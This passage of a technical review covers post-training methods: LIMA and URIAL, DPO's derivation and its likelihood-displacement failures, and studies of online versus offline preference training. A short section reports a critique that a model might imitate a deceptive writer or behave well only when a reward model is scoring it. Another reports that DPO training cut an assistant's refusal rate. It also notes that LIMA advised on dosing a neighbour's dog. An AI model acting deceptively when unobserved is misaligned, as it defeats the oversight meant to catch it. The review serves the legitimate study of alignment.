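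Lin and colleagues then wrote a 1,011-token prompt called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three sample exchanges. In one exchange, the assistant politely declines to help torture a friend who stole money. They tested the prompt on 1,000 requests, with GPT-4 and ChatGPT scoring the answers from 1 to 5. Base models given the prompt scored higher than two of the three official assistants built on them.

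Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, an established test that includes a follow-up question and gives scores from 1 to 10. There the official assistants were ahead on average for every base model, and some of the gaps were large:

| Base model | Lin and colleagues' test: URIAL | Official assistant | MT-Bench: URIAL | Official assistant |
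|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.83 | 6.53 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 4.63 | 4.44 | 6.67 | 6.85 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.74 | 4.67 | 7.11 | 7.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | – | – | 6.40 | 8.74 |
| GPT-4 | – | – | 6.50 | 8.99 |

Much of the difference came from the follow-up questions. The GPT-4 base model with URIAL scored 7.96 on first answers, compared with 8.96 for GPT-4 itself. On second answers it scored only 5.04, compared with 9.03. All of URIAL's examples are single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's score on second answers rose from 5.31 to 6.44. LIMA's 30 dialogues had a similar effect.

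The prompt also contributed less to URIAL's results than it first seemed. The published results relied on always choosing the most probable next token and on a penalty for repetition. With these settings, a base version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on first answers with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with SFT on the same examples. The two did about equally well on first answers when the examples were good, but SFT was clearly better on second answers.

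URIAL avoided training, but it used the results of other people's RLHF. Lin and colleagues noticed that users liked how ChatGPT and GPT-4 structured their answers, supposed that human feedback had taught the models this style, and imitated it in their examples. They adapted their general instructions from Llama-2-chat's. But a prompt doesn't have to borrow from RLHF models. Anthropic wrote its prompt of invented conversations in 2021, before there were any RLHF assistants of this kind to copy.

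### Thirteen refusals

Only 13 of LIMA's training prompts asked for something toxic or malicious, and the researchers answered these with full or partial refusals. On 30 sensitive test prompts, LIMA responded safely 80 percent of the time, but on only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was only implied. When a user wanted to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and discussed doses. As the forum critique pointed out, Zhou and colleagues didn't give the sensitive prompts to the other assistants, so LIMA's 80 percent can't be compared with theirs.

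Chen and colleagues provide a comparison on a common base model, Llama-2-7B. They measured how harmful each version's responses to dangerous requests were, with lower scores being better:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Harm score | Maths problems solved |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base model | 3.84 | 3.7% |
| Trained on LIMA's examples | 4.63 | 5.8% |
| With the URIAL prompt | 1.29 | 4.9% |
| Llama-2-chat (SFT and RLHF) | 1.00 | 23.0% |
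| Base model with only its last layer retrained | 1.00 | 14.0% |

Fine-tuning on LIMA's examples made the base model more harmful, probably because they taught it to answer questions and included few refusals. SFT may still be able to teach refusal, since a prompt with a single refusal in it removed most of the harm without any training. Llama-2-chat also differed from the LIMA version in both its data and its algorithm.

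The last row comes from an attempt to measure how superficial alignment is. The final layer of a language model turns its internal state into a score for each possible next token. Chen and colleagues trained only this layer of the base model to reproduce Llama-2-chat's output probabilities. They regard anything a model can learn this way as superficial. Averaged over two model sizes, the method recovered all of the improvement in safety, 78 percent of the improvement in truthfulness and 58 percent in maths.

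So refusing harmful requests, at least in the form these tests used, takes only a shallow change to the model. But Chen and colleagues found that change by copying a model that had already been through RLHF. Their result doesn't show how easily someone could have found it without a model to copy.

The forum critique makes a more theoretical argument against relying on a few examples. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writers, including deceptive ones, and a deceptive writer who behaves well for a while would produce the same 1,000 examples as an honest one. Supervised training therefore can't rule out the deceptive writer, but RLHF might, because it no longer trains the model purely as a predictor. One reader replied that eliminating every bad response was never part of the hypothesis. The argument also partly applies to RLHF, since a model could behave well whenever the reward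 model scores its responses and badly otherwise.

### When more examples keep helping

The most direct challenge to LIMA's conclusion about quantity came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on increasing numbers of examples, from 100 up to as many as 10,000, and scored the results with standard tests of maths, coding, instruction following and questions that need several steps of reasoning. The scores roughly followed a power law,

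$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Each doubling of the data multiplies the accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. This can't continue forever, because accuracy stops at 100 percent, but it hadn't levelled off after 1,000 examples.

To see what the models learned from the extra examples, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o sort their mistakes in maths and multi-step questions. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after about 100 examples, but reasoning mistakes kept falling as the number of examples grew.

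They also trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 worked maths problems. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, the LIMA version got 14.7 percent right and the maths version 46.5 percent. Yet when GPT-4o compared the answers using LIMA's own judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4 percent of the time and the maths version's 0.24 percent of the time. This is a serious problem for any claim about alignment that rests only on preferences, including LIMA's win rates. GPT-4o was a poor judge here because it rewarded a chatty style over a correct answer. (On the multi-step questions it usually preferred the more accurate model.)

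Raghavendra and colleagues tested only SFT, not RLHF. Their results show that 1,000 general examples are too few for some skills, but not that models need reinforcement learning to acquire those skills. More supervised examples of the right kind also closed part of the gap.

A few thousand maths problems might only make a model use an existing ability more reliably, so the results also don't show that the models learned to reason from scratch. Both sides of the dispute can accept that scores rise with more data, because the original hypothesis included no definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities" and no standard for how good a performance had to be.

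### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced these terms with a quantity. They define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If the program can use a language model, the definition is

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

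Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that has access to them. The program's length doesn't include the size of the model. Without a model, a program that solves maths problems written in English would presumably have to be very long. The hypothesis is then that, for many such tasks, a short program is enough if it has access to a pretrained model.

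Nobody can compute the shortest program in general, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short ones. Some of their programs contained a compressed prompt, others contained compressed training examples and fine-tuned the model on them, and others contained a small set of changes to the parameters. This allows URIAL, LIMA and compact forms of fine-tuning to be compared by program length. Prompts worked best among the shortest programs, training examples among those of middle length, and parameter changes among the longest.

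The programs were often tiny. One of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2 percent on GSM8K. Without a program, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6 and 29.6 percent. A program of 151 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent. On a computer-graded test of following instructions, every model needed no more than a little over 1.25 megabytes to reach its best score.

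Reaching the best score could take a much longer program. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the score on GSM8K kept rising until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to explain the results of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a short program can get a good score while a much longer one may get a better score. They also reject Chen and colleagues' use of the last layer as a test of superficiality, because retraining that layer gave programs that were neither short nor very accurate.

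They then repeated the measurements on models that had been through post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining. Before post-training, Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to reach its best maths score and about 3 megabytes to reach its best score on instructions. Afterwards, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes had little effect on either score. Post-training had made the necessary program hundreds or thousands of times shorter and raised the best scores. This may be partly because the developers had included the training data for both tests in post-training.

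The superficial alignment hypothesis holds in a weaker form, that a pretrained model needs little additional information to answer in the right format and do fairly well at many tasks. The stronger claim, that about a thousand examples are enough to get the best out of a model, is false for maths and probably for other skills. The evidence from program lengths comes from testing base models released in 2025 on maths, translation and instruction following, so it doesn't show how much information GPT-3 would have needed in 2022, or how much any model needs to be honest and harmless.

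### Why a small change can still need reinforcement learning

Even if it were entirely true, a laboratory couldn't use the hypothesis to choose between SFT and reinforcement learning, because the hypothesis concerns how much a model has to change, while the choice depends on how to find the right change. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count only the length of the finished program, not the data and computation used to find it. Just as a safe's combination is short but hard to guess, a style of answering might fit into a short prompt but take thousands of human comparisons to discover.

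Reinforcement learning can also produce very small changes. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths problems while adjusting only a handful of numbers. With 13 adjustable numbers (26 bytes), reinforcement learning raised the model's GSM8K score from 76 to 91 percent, while SFT raised it to 83 percent. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95 and 84 percent. SFT needed changes 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well as reinforcement learning.

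Morris and colleagues suggest an explanation. An example response contains a lot of information, including accidental choices of wording, and SFT trains the model to reproduce all of it. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards, each sampled answer gives the model at most one bit of useful information, so what it learns may fit into a much smaller change.

Some of the improvement may have been a matter of format. In a second set of experiments, with a different set-up, the model scored 88.2 percent on GSM8K before training, and training 13 numbers raised this only to 91.8 percent. The gains were larger on harder tests, where the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent.

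Nathan Lambert accepts that post-training mostly draws out what a base model can already do, but he thinks it is wrong to call the result superficial. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* (2025), he calls reinforcement learning's success on maths the "ultimate endorsement" of this view, because a few thousand problems can achieve more than millions of supervised examples. Zhou and colleagues played down reinforcement learning because of the same belief about pretraining, but Lambert takes that belief as a reason to expect reinforcement learning to work well. However, his evidence comes from problems whose answers a computer can check, and Morris and colleagues started from a model that was already an assistant. Neither shows that reinforcement learning is the better way to turn a base model into an assistant.

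## Can preference data be used without reinforcement learning?

LIMA's training data contained only good answers, whereas preference data also records which answers people liked less. The best-known way to use preference data without reinforcement learning is DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023. They derived it from the objective that PPO maximises in RLHF, so in theory the two methods should produce the same model.

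### From the RLHF objective to a classification loss

For a single prompt $x$, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward after the KL penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose that the policy can assign any probabilities it likes to the possible responses. The best policy then has an exact formula:

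$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each response starts with its probability under the reference model, and the formula multiplies this by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see that no policy can do better, rewrite the objective in terms of $\pi^*$:

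$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so the maximum is at $\pi=\pi^*$. Rafailov and colleagues credit this result to work going back to 2007.

For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If their rewards are 0 and 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5, the first response keeps its weight of 0.8, because $e^0=1$, and the second gets $0.2\times e^{2}\approx 1.48$. The weights add up to 2.28, so the best policy gives the responses probabilities of about 0.35 and 0.65. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the second response would get more than 99.9 percent.

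This calculation is impossible for real text because $Z(x)$ adds up every response the model could write. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. RLHF uses reinforcement learning to approach the best policy without computing the sum. DPO instead solves the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

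In the example, the first term is about −0.41 for one response and 0.59 for the other. Adding the second term, which is 0.41 for both, gives the original rewards of 0 and 1.

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels and the sum that nobody could compute disappears. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, leaves a loss for each comparison:

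$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y_w)-u(y_l)]\big),\qquad u(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $u(y)$ is the policy's log-ratio for a response, written as a difference of two logarithms. This is the reward model's loss from the 2022 recipe, with the log-ratios, multiplied by $\beta$, in place of the scores. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero, the predicted chance that the judge prefers $y_w$ is 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log-ratio of the preferred response to +2 and lowers that of the rejected one to −1. The margin is then $0.1\times(2+1)=0.3$, the predicted preference is 0.57, and the loss is 0.55.

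The size of each update depends on how wrong the prediction still is. The update's weight is 0.5 at the start, 0.43 in the example, and close to zero once the margin is large. Rafailov and colleagues tried raising the probability of preferred responses and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting, and got meaningless text on the harder tasks. The simpler loss keeps lowering the probability of rejected responses, however improbable they already are.

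### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. In the first task, GPT-2-large continued film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier produced the comparisons, so the researchers knew the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model, even when PPO used the classifier's scores directly. That version of PPO had better information and the same theoretical optimum, so it must have fallen short because its optimisation failed to reach that optimum. DPO was therefore easier to get right, but a better-tuned PPO might have closed the gap.

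The second task was summarising Reddit posts, using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the comparisons OpenAI had collected for its 2020 experiment. With each method at its best sampling temperature, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. DPO's best win rate was also higher than best-of-n's. More random sampling made PPO's summaries much worse but affected DPO's less. Human judges comparing the two directly preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36 percent of the time, and PPO's did so 26 percent of the time.

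The third task was the closest to building an assistant. Pythia-2.8B, another open model, learned from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO did about as well as best-of-128, or better, and it was the only method that improved on the dataset's preferred responses and needed little enough computation to be practical. But this test had no working PPO model, because the one the researchers found online did no better than the base model. They treated best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO.

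The paper therefore shows that DPO could match PPO on summaries, but not whether it could do so for assistants. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) cites several later experiments in which online methods did better than DPO.

Even so, DPO trains a model on human preferences without a separate reward model, sampling from the current policy or a policy-gradient update, which are three of the recipe's five ingredients. Some successors remove more. SimPO, a baseline in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (Najafi and Fyshe, 2025), also needs no reference model during training. All of these methods still need comparisons, so a person or a model has to produce worse responses as well as better ones.

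### When both responses become less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. In the example above, log-ratios of −2 and −5 would give the same loss as +2 and −1, although the preferred response would be about a seventh as probable as it was before DPO training. The rest of its original probability must go to other responses, and the loss doesn't directly control which ones.

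In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can reverse what a model learns. They trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never" as the reply to a single prompt. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

Their explanation is geometric. A language model scores each token by how well the token's vector lines up with the model's internal state. Training on this pair pushes the internal state along the difference between the vectors for "No" and "Never". Much of what the two vectors have in common cancels out, and the remaining direction can line up with the vector for "Yes".

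The same thing happened with refusals. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant from Meta. They marked refusals as better than compliance and trained the model with DPO. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. In more than 70 percent of the pairs both responses were refusals, so the model was mostly trained to prefer one refusal to another. PPO has some protection against this failure because it samples new responses during training. If the model begins to comply, the reward model can give those responses low scores, provided it distinguishes them from refusals.

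Better data also solved the problem. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5 percent of pairs whose responses differed most by a measure based on the model's internal states, DPO raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term to the loss also kept the refusal rate from falling, but raised it less. Training on a more varied set of responses with human labels caused no displacement.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) found that displacement also occurs on test prompts, where both preferred and rejected responses became much less probable. Displacement can also help. Song and colleagues describe a case in which the dataset contains only mediocre responses. If the model has learned what makes some responses better than others, it can move probability from both responses in a pair to an excellent one outside the dataset. "Yes" gained probability from "No" and "Never" in much the same way, so whether displacement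 helps depends on what the model generalises from the pair.

### Responses missing from the dataset

In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same optimum, but the derivation does not establish how well a finite dataset identifies it. Song and colleagues give an example with three responses, of which the reference model produces only the first two. The ideal policy divides all its probability between those two. A DPO policy could fit the data almost as well by giving each of them slightly too little probability and the rest to the third response, which no judge has seen. RLHF would penalize this because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples and is infinite for a response the reference model never produces.

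Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty is never infinite. In the more general result, DPO's guarantee depends on the largest factor by which any policy can make a response more probable than the reference model did, which can be enormous for text. RLHF's guarantee depends only on policies within a limited KL distance of the reference model, provided the reward model's scores are bounded. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also raises doubts about whether a fixed dataset can cover enough responses for the strongest models.

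*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) points out that the proof shows a bad policy can satisfy DPO's conditions, but not that training would find it. The paper also identifies a fault that remains even with good coverage and unlimited, correctly generated comparisons. DPO's derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probabilities to responses, but a real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so changing the probability of one response changes others.

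In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the model starts by giving them equal probability. It has only one parameter, and any change that makes the first response more probable makes the second less probable. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and the third, so DPO raises the probability of the first and lowers that of the second, which is the best. With $\beta=1$, the probabilities would become about 67, 9 and 24 percent, and the average reward would fall from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would move the parameter the other way. The example shows that DPO can fail like this, but not how often it does so in models with billions of parameters, which are far more flexible.

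Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the loss for each response, so that the policy doesn't have to account for the whole reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4 percent before training to 27.1 percent with DPO and 39.3 percent with AuxDPO. They did not run PPO, and exam questions are a narrow test of an assistant.

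Song and colleagues address coverage with HyPO, which uses the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds a KL penalty on fresh samples from the current policy, which need no labels. On the Reddit task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO raised the win rate against the reference summaries from DPO's 44.4 percent to 50.5 percent, as judged by GPT-4, and reduced the distance from the reference model from 69 to 49. PPO's published win rate on the task was still higher. In a conversation test, DPO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09.

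HyPO doesn't need a reward model, but it reintroduces sampling from the current policy. It also reintroduces a kind of policy gradient, because its penalty changes each sample's probability in proportion to that sample's log-ratio. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes another remedy, making DPO online with new comparisons of the current policy's responses. Both remedies suggest that sampling is harder to replace than the reward model.

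### Were simpler losses available in 2022?

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, which laboratories were already using. But the mathematics it relies on was older. The Bradley-Terry model dates from 1952, and the formula for the best policy was known by 2007.

Researchers had other losses that compared two responses. *BRIO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented one for summaries in March 2022, the same month as the InstructGPT paper, and cited similar ranking losses from as early as 2011. The model wrote several summaries of each article, and training made the better ones more probable than the worse ones. An ordinary SFT loss on the reference summary preserved the model's ability to write. The paper described the method as more stable than reinforcement learning. The method raised the score of BART, an existing summarisation model, from 44.3 to 47.8 on a standard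 measure of word overlap with the reference summary.

BRIO's training also used that measure to decide which summaries counted as better, so it involved no human comparisons. In October 2022, *Calibrating Sequence Likelihood Improves Conditional Language Generation* (Zhao, Khalman and colleagues) used similarity to reference texts in much the same way. BRIO's loss could have used human rankings instead of an automatic measure, and OpenAI had tens of thousands of such rankings.

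Google researchers made this substitution in May 2023, the month DPO appeared. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used the loss

$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}}\mid x)$$

The first part pushes the two responses apart until the gap between their log-probabilities reaches $\delta$, then stops. The second part is an SFT loss with weight $\lambda$ on a good response, $y_{\text{ref}}$, which keeps the model close to where it started. Zhao and colleagues applied it to OpenAI's Reddit comparisons, using a 770-million-parameter version of Google's T5. An 11-billion-parameter ranking model, trained on the same comparisons, judged the results against summaries written by people:

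| Training method | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---:|---:|
| SFT on Reddit users' summaries | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| Further SFT on the preferred summary in each comparison | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| Further SFT on the best of 8 samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF directly on the comparisons | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| SLiC-HF on samples ordered by the ranking model | 86.2% | 38.0 |

The third row, SFT on the highest-scoring samples, is close to the control missing from InstructGPT. It helped, but much less than a loss that also used the worse samples. Length explains some of the difference, and the judge was the same model that had selected the samples. But people agreed with the ranking. They compared a reference summary with one from each of three models, and chose the SLiC-HF summary as the best 73 percent of the time and the one from SFT on the best samples 5 percent of the time. SLiC-HF also did better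 among summaries of similar length. This suggests that a good part of what PPO adds to SFT comes from learning from bad responses, which a model can do without a policy gradient.

Zhao and colleagues also compared SLiC-HF's summaries with those from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model of 2020. People preferred SLiC-HF's summaries 66 percent of the time when the ranking model had ordered its training samples, and 56 percent of the time when an ordinary reward model had chosen them. The second result was not a statistically significant lead. SLiC-HF's summaries were a few words longer, and at equal length the two methods were about even. People had no significant preference between the SFT models that the two methods started from.

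The versions that people judged still used a separate model to rank samples, although the samples came from the SFT model and were not regenerated during training. The version trained directly on the comparisons was less reliable. Its summaries kept getting longer during training, and Zhao and colleagues relied on the ranking model to decide when to stop training.

So by late 2022, when OpenAI trained text-davinci-003, a laboratory could have combined a published ranking loss with human comparisons it already had. This would have been risky, because the published losses had been used with automatic metrics on narrow tasks, while PPO had already worked with human judgments of summaries and of responses to customers' requests.

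## Does it help to train on the model's own answers?

DPO learns from a fixed set of comparisons, while PPO keeps sampling new answers and scoring them with a reward model. The new answers seem to help, because methods that use them usually beat methods that don't. This is puzzling, since no person judges the new answers, and the reward model's only information about human preferences comes from the same comparisons that DPO uses.

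In most reinforcement learning, new attempts provide new information. A program that learns chess by playing, for example, gets the result of each new game, which couldn't be worked out from its earlier data. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, point out that RLHF lacks this advantage. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the same point using the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Turning comparisons into a reward model can lose information about what people prefer but can't add any, and sampling from the policy can't add any either.

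### Why theory predicts a tie

Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, RLHF and DPO produce the same model. They assume that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, that the policy network can represent the best policy, and that training finds the optimum.

The proof is short. DPO's loss is the reward model's loss with $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, so if both can express the same functions, the same comparisons lead them to the same one:

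$$\hat r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Putting this reward into the RLHF objective cancels the reference model and leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big]=-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{DPO}}\big]$$

The right side reaches its maximum, zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$. Reinforcement learning therefore arrives at the same model as DPO, but less directly. This is true regardless of how many comparisons there are or which answers they cover.

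Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) reach a less balanced conclusion in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. They prove that every policy PPO can reach also minimises DPO's loss, but that some policies that minimise DPO's loss are not solutions for PPO. Their counterexample is much like Song and colleagues' three-response example, but they also found a milder version of the problem in a toy experiment with eight prompts and eight possible answers. DPO raised one answer's probability from 0.11 to 0.23 even though that answer was missing from the comparisons, while PPO's KL penalty kept such answers improbable.

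### The same loss on different answers

A fair test has to change where the answers come from while keeping the loss the same. Tang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, did this with IPO, a relative of DPO that pushes the gap between the two log-ratios toward a fixed target. They used a model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges, both to relabel four public sets of comparisons, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, and later to grade the trained policies. All the policies had 770 million parameters. The offline policies learned directly from the relabelled comparisons, while the online policies learned from pairs of their own answers, ranked by a preference model trained on the same comparisons.

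Online training reached a higher peak win rate than offline training on all four datasets. The advantage was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Better tuning probably doesn't explain it, because Tang and colleagues tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, a setting that earlier work had tuned on summaries.

They then tested one possible cause, that online training simply provides a wider variety of answers. They saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run, as expected. Training on them in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chat data, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. So for most of these tasks, a model benefits from training on an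 answer around the time it is likely to write it.

The quality of the answers didn't explain the gap either. Tang and colleagues trained a new policy offline on pairs of very good answers from a finished online policy, and it improved only slightly on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model, where training started.

When used as classifiers, the offline policies picked the better answer in the original dataset 60 to 70 percent of the time, while the online policies did so less than half the time. But the online policies wrote better answers, and using larger policies, with up to 11 billion parameters, narrowed this gap only slowly. The experiments used prompts from the training data, so they don't show how either method handles new kinds of requests.

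Swamy and colleagues ran a similar test with the DPO loss, using OpenAI's Reddit comparisons and Pythia models of 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. The offline version learned from the human comparisons. For the online version, the SFT model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model trained on the same comparisons ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. Every other setting was the same. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher. The gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the human comparisons.

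The reward model could also improve a model already trained with DPO. Swamy and colleagues sampled summaries from the offline DPO model, ranked them the same way and trained on the new pairs. This raised the win rate further without new human judgments.

### Is judging easier than writing?

Swamy and colleagues rejected the explanation that a model's own answers are valuable in themselves, which is roughly what Tang and colleagues had concluded. They argued that it gives no mechanism, because the labels come from the reward model, and that in principle one could compute the best policy for a given reward model without sampling. The second argument is a weak objection to a claim about real training, which has to use samples of some kind because it can't sum over every possible answer.

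Swamy and colleagues tested other explanations by experiment. Nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate, though it should have helped if extra samples made the optimisation easier. A better KL penalty couldn't be the whole reason, since both versions used the same one. If reward models did better because they could learn from a more varied set of answers, the benefit should disappear when all the answers come from one model. But online DPO still improved the model that had been through offline DPO when all the pairs were written by the SFT model and labelled by GPT-4o.

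Another result from the same experiment fits less well with their argument. When online DPO started from the SFT model, its usual advantage over offline DPO disappeared. Swamy and colleagues found this unsurprising, because the reward model was now relabelling much the same summaries that the offline version had learned from. But it suggests that a good part of the original advantage came from where the summaries in the pairs came from, as Tang and colleagues would expect. It's hard to be sure, because the labeler also changed from people to GPT-4o, which was the final judge as well.

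Another explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar answers than policies do. Swamy and colleagues found that a separate reward model predicted held-out human choices better than the reward implied by a DPO policy, even though the two had the same starting point and training data. It was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. They still had to explain why the reward model was better.

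They argue that judging is easier to learn than writing. In a maze, for example, you can recognise a good path by checking that it reaches the exit without going through a wall, but to produce one you have to know which way to turn at every point. A limited number of comparisons may be enough to learn a fairly simple judge. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are best according to some simple judge, while DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons for complicated reasons. On this account, the reward model helps by ruling out many bad policies, even though it adds no information.

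Summaries seem to be a task of this kind, since a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at choosing among its summaries as one of the same size. Swamy and colleagues also predicted that the advantage of online training would disappear when judging was as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways:

- They cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing much simpler. Online DPO then improved on offline DPO by about 1 percentage point at most.
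- They rewarded summaries for overlapping with a particular human-written summary. A judge would have to know that summary, and anyone who knew it could simply copy it. Online DPO brought no improvement, although a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

Both results fit the explanation but don't establish it. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers more of them, and a theory based on coverage would predict the same result. Swamy and colleagues didn't directly measure how complicated a judge or a writer has to be. Their evidence comes from summaries, but an assistant's reward model also has to judge other kinds of text, such as poems and programs.

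### Fresh answers or a policy gradient?

None of the online models in these two studies used a policy gradient, so the benefit of training on a model's own answers doesn't depend on PPO. Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that the algorithm matters as well. They compared DPO, PPO and iterative DPO, which repeats DPO in rounds, with a reward model or a set of tests labelling new answers:

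| Test | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's dialogue data: reward-model score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety data: safe answers | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety data: helpfulness score | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| Programming contests: problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

The first three rows are for Llama-2-7B and the last is for Code Llama 34B. On dialogue, iterative DPO closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 rated PPO's answers better than iterative DPO's 36 percent of the time and worse 28 percent of the time, with the rest ties. On the safety task, the two were equally safe, but PPO was much more helpful.

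DPO's safety score depended heavily on its training data. When DPO started from a model trained on general instructions, the resulting model gave safe answers 55.4 percent of the time. Further SFT on safe answers raised this to 71.8 percent, and removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8 percent. Iterative DPO reached 99.7 percent in its second round without this filtering.

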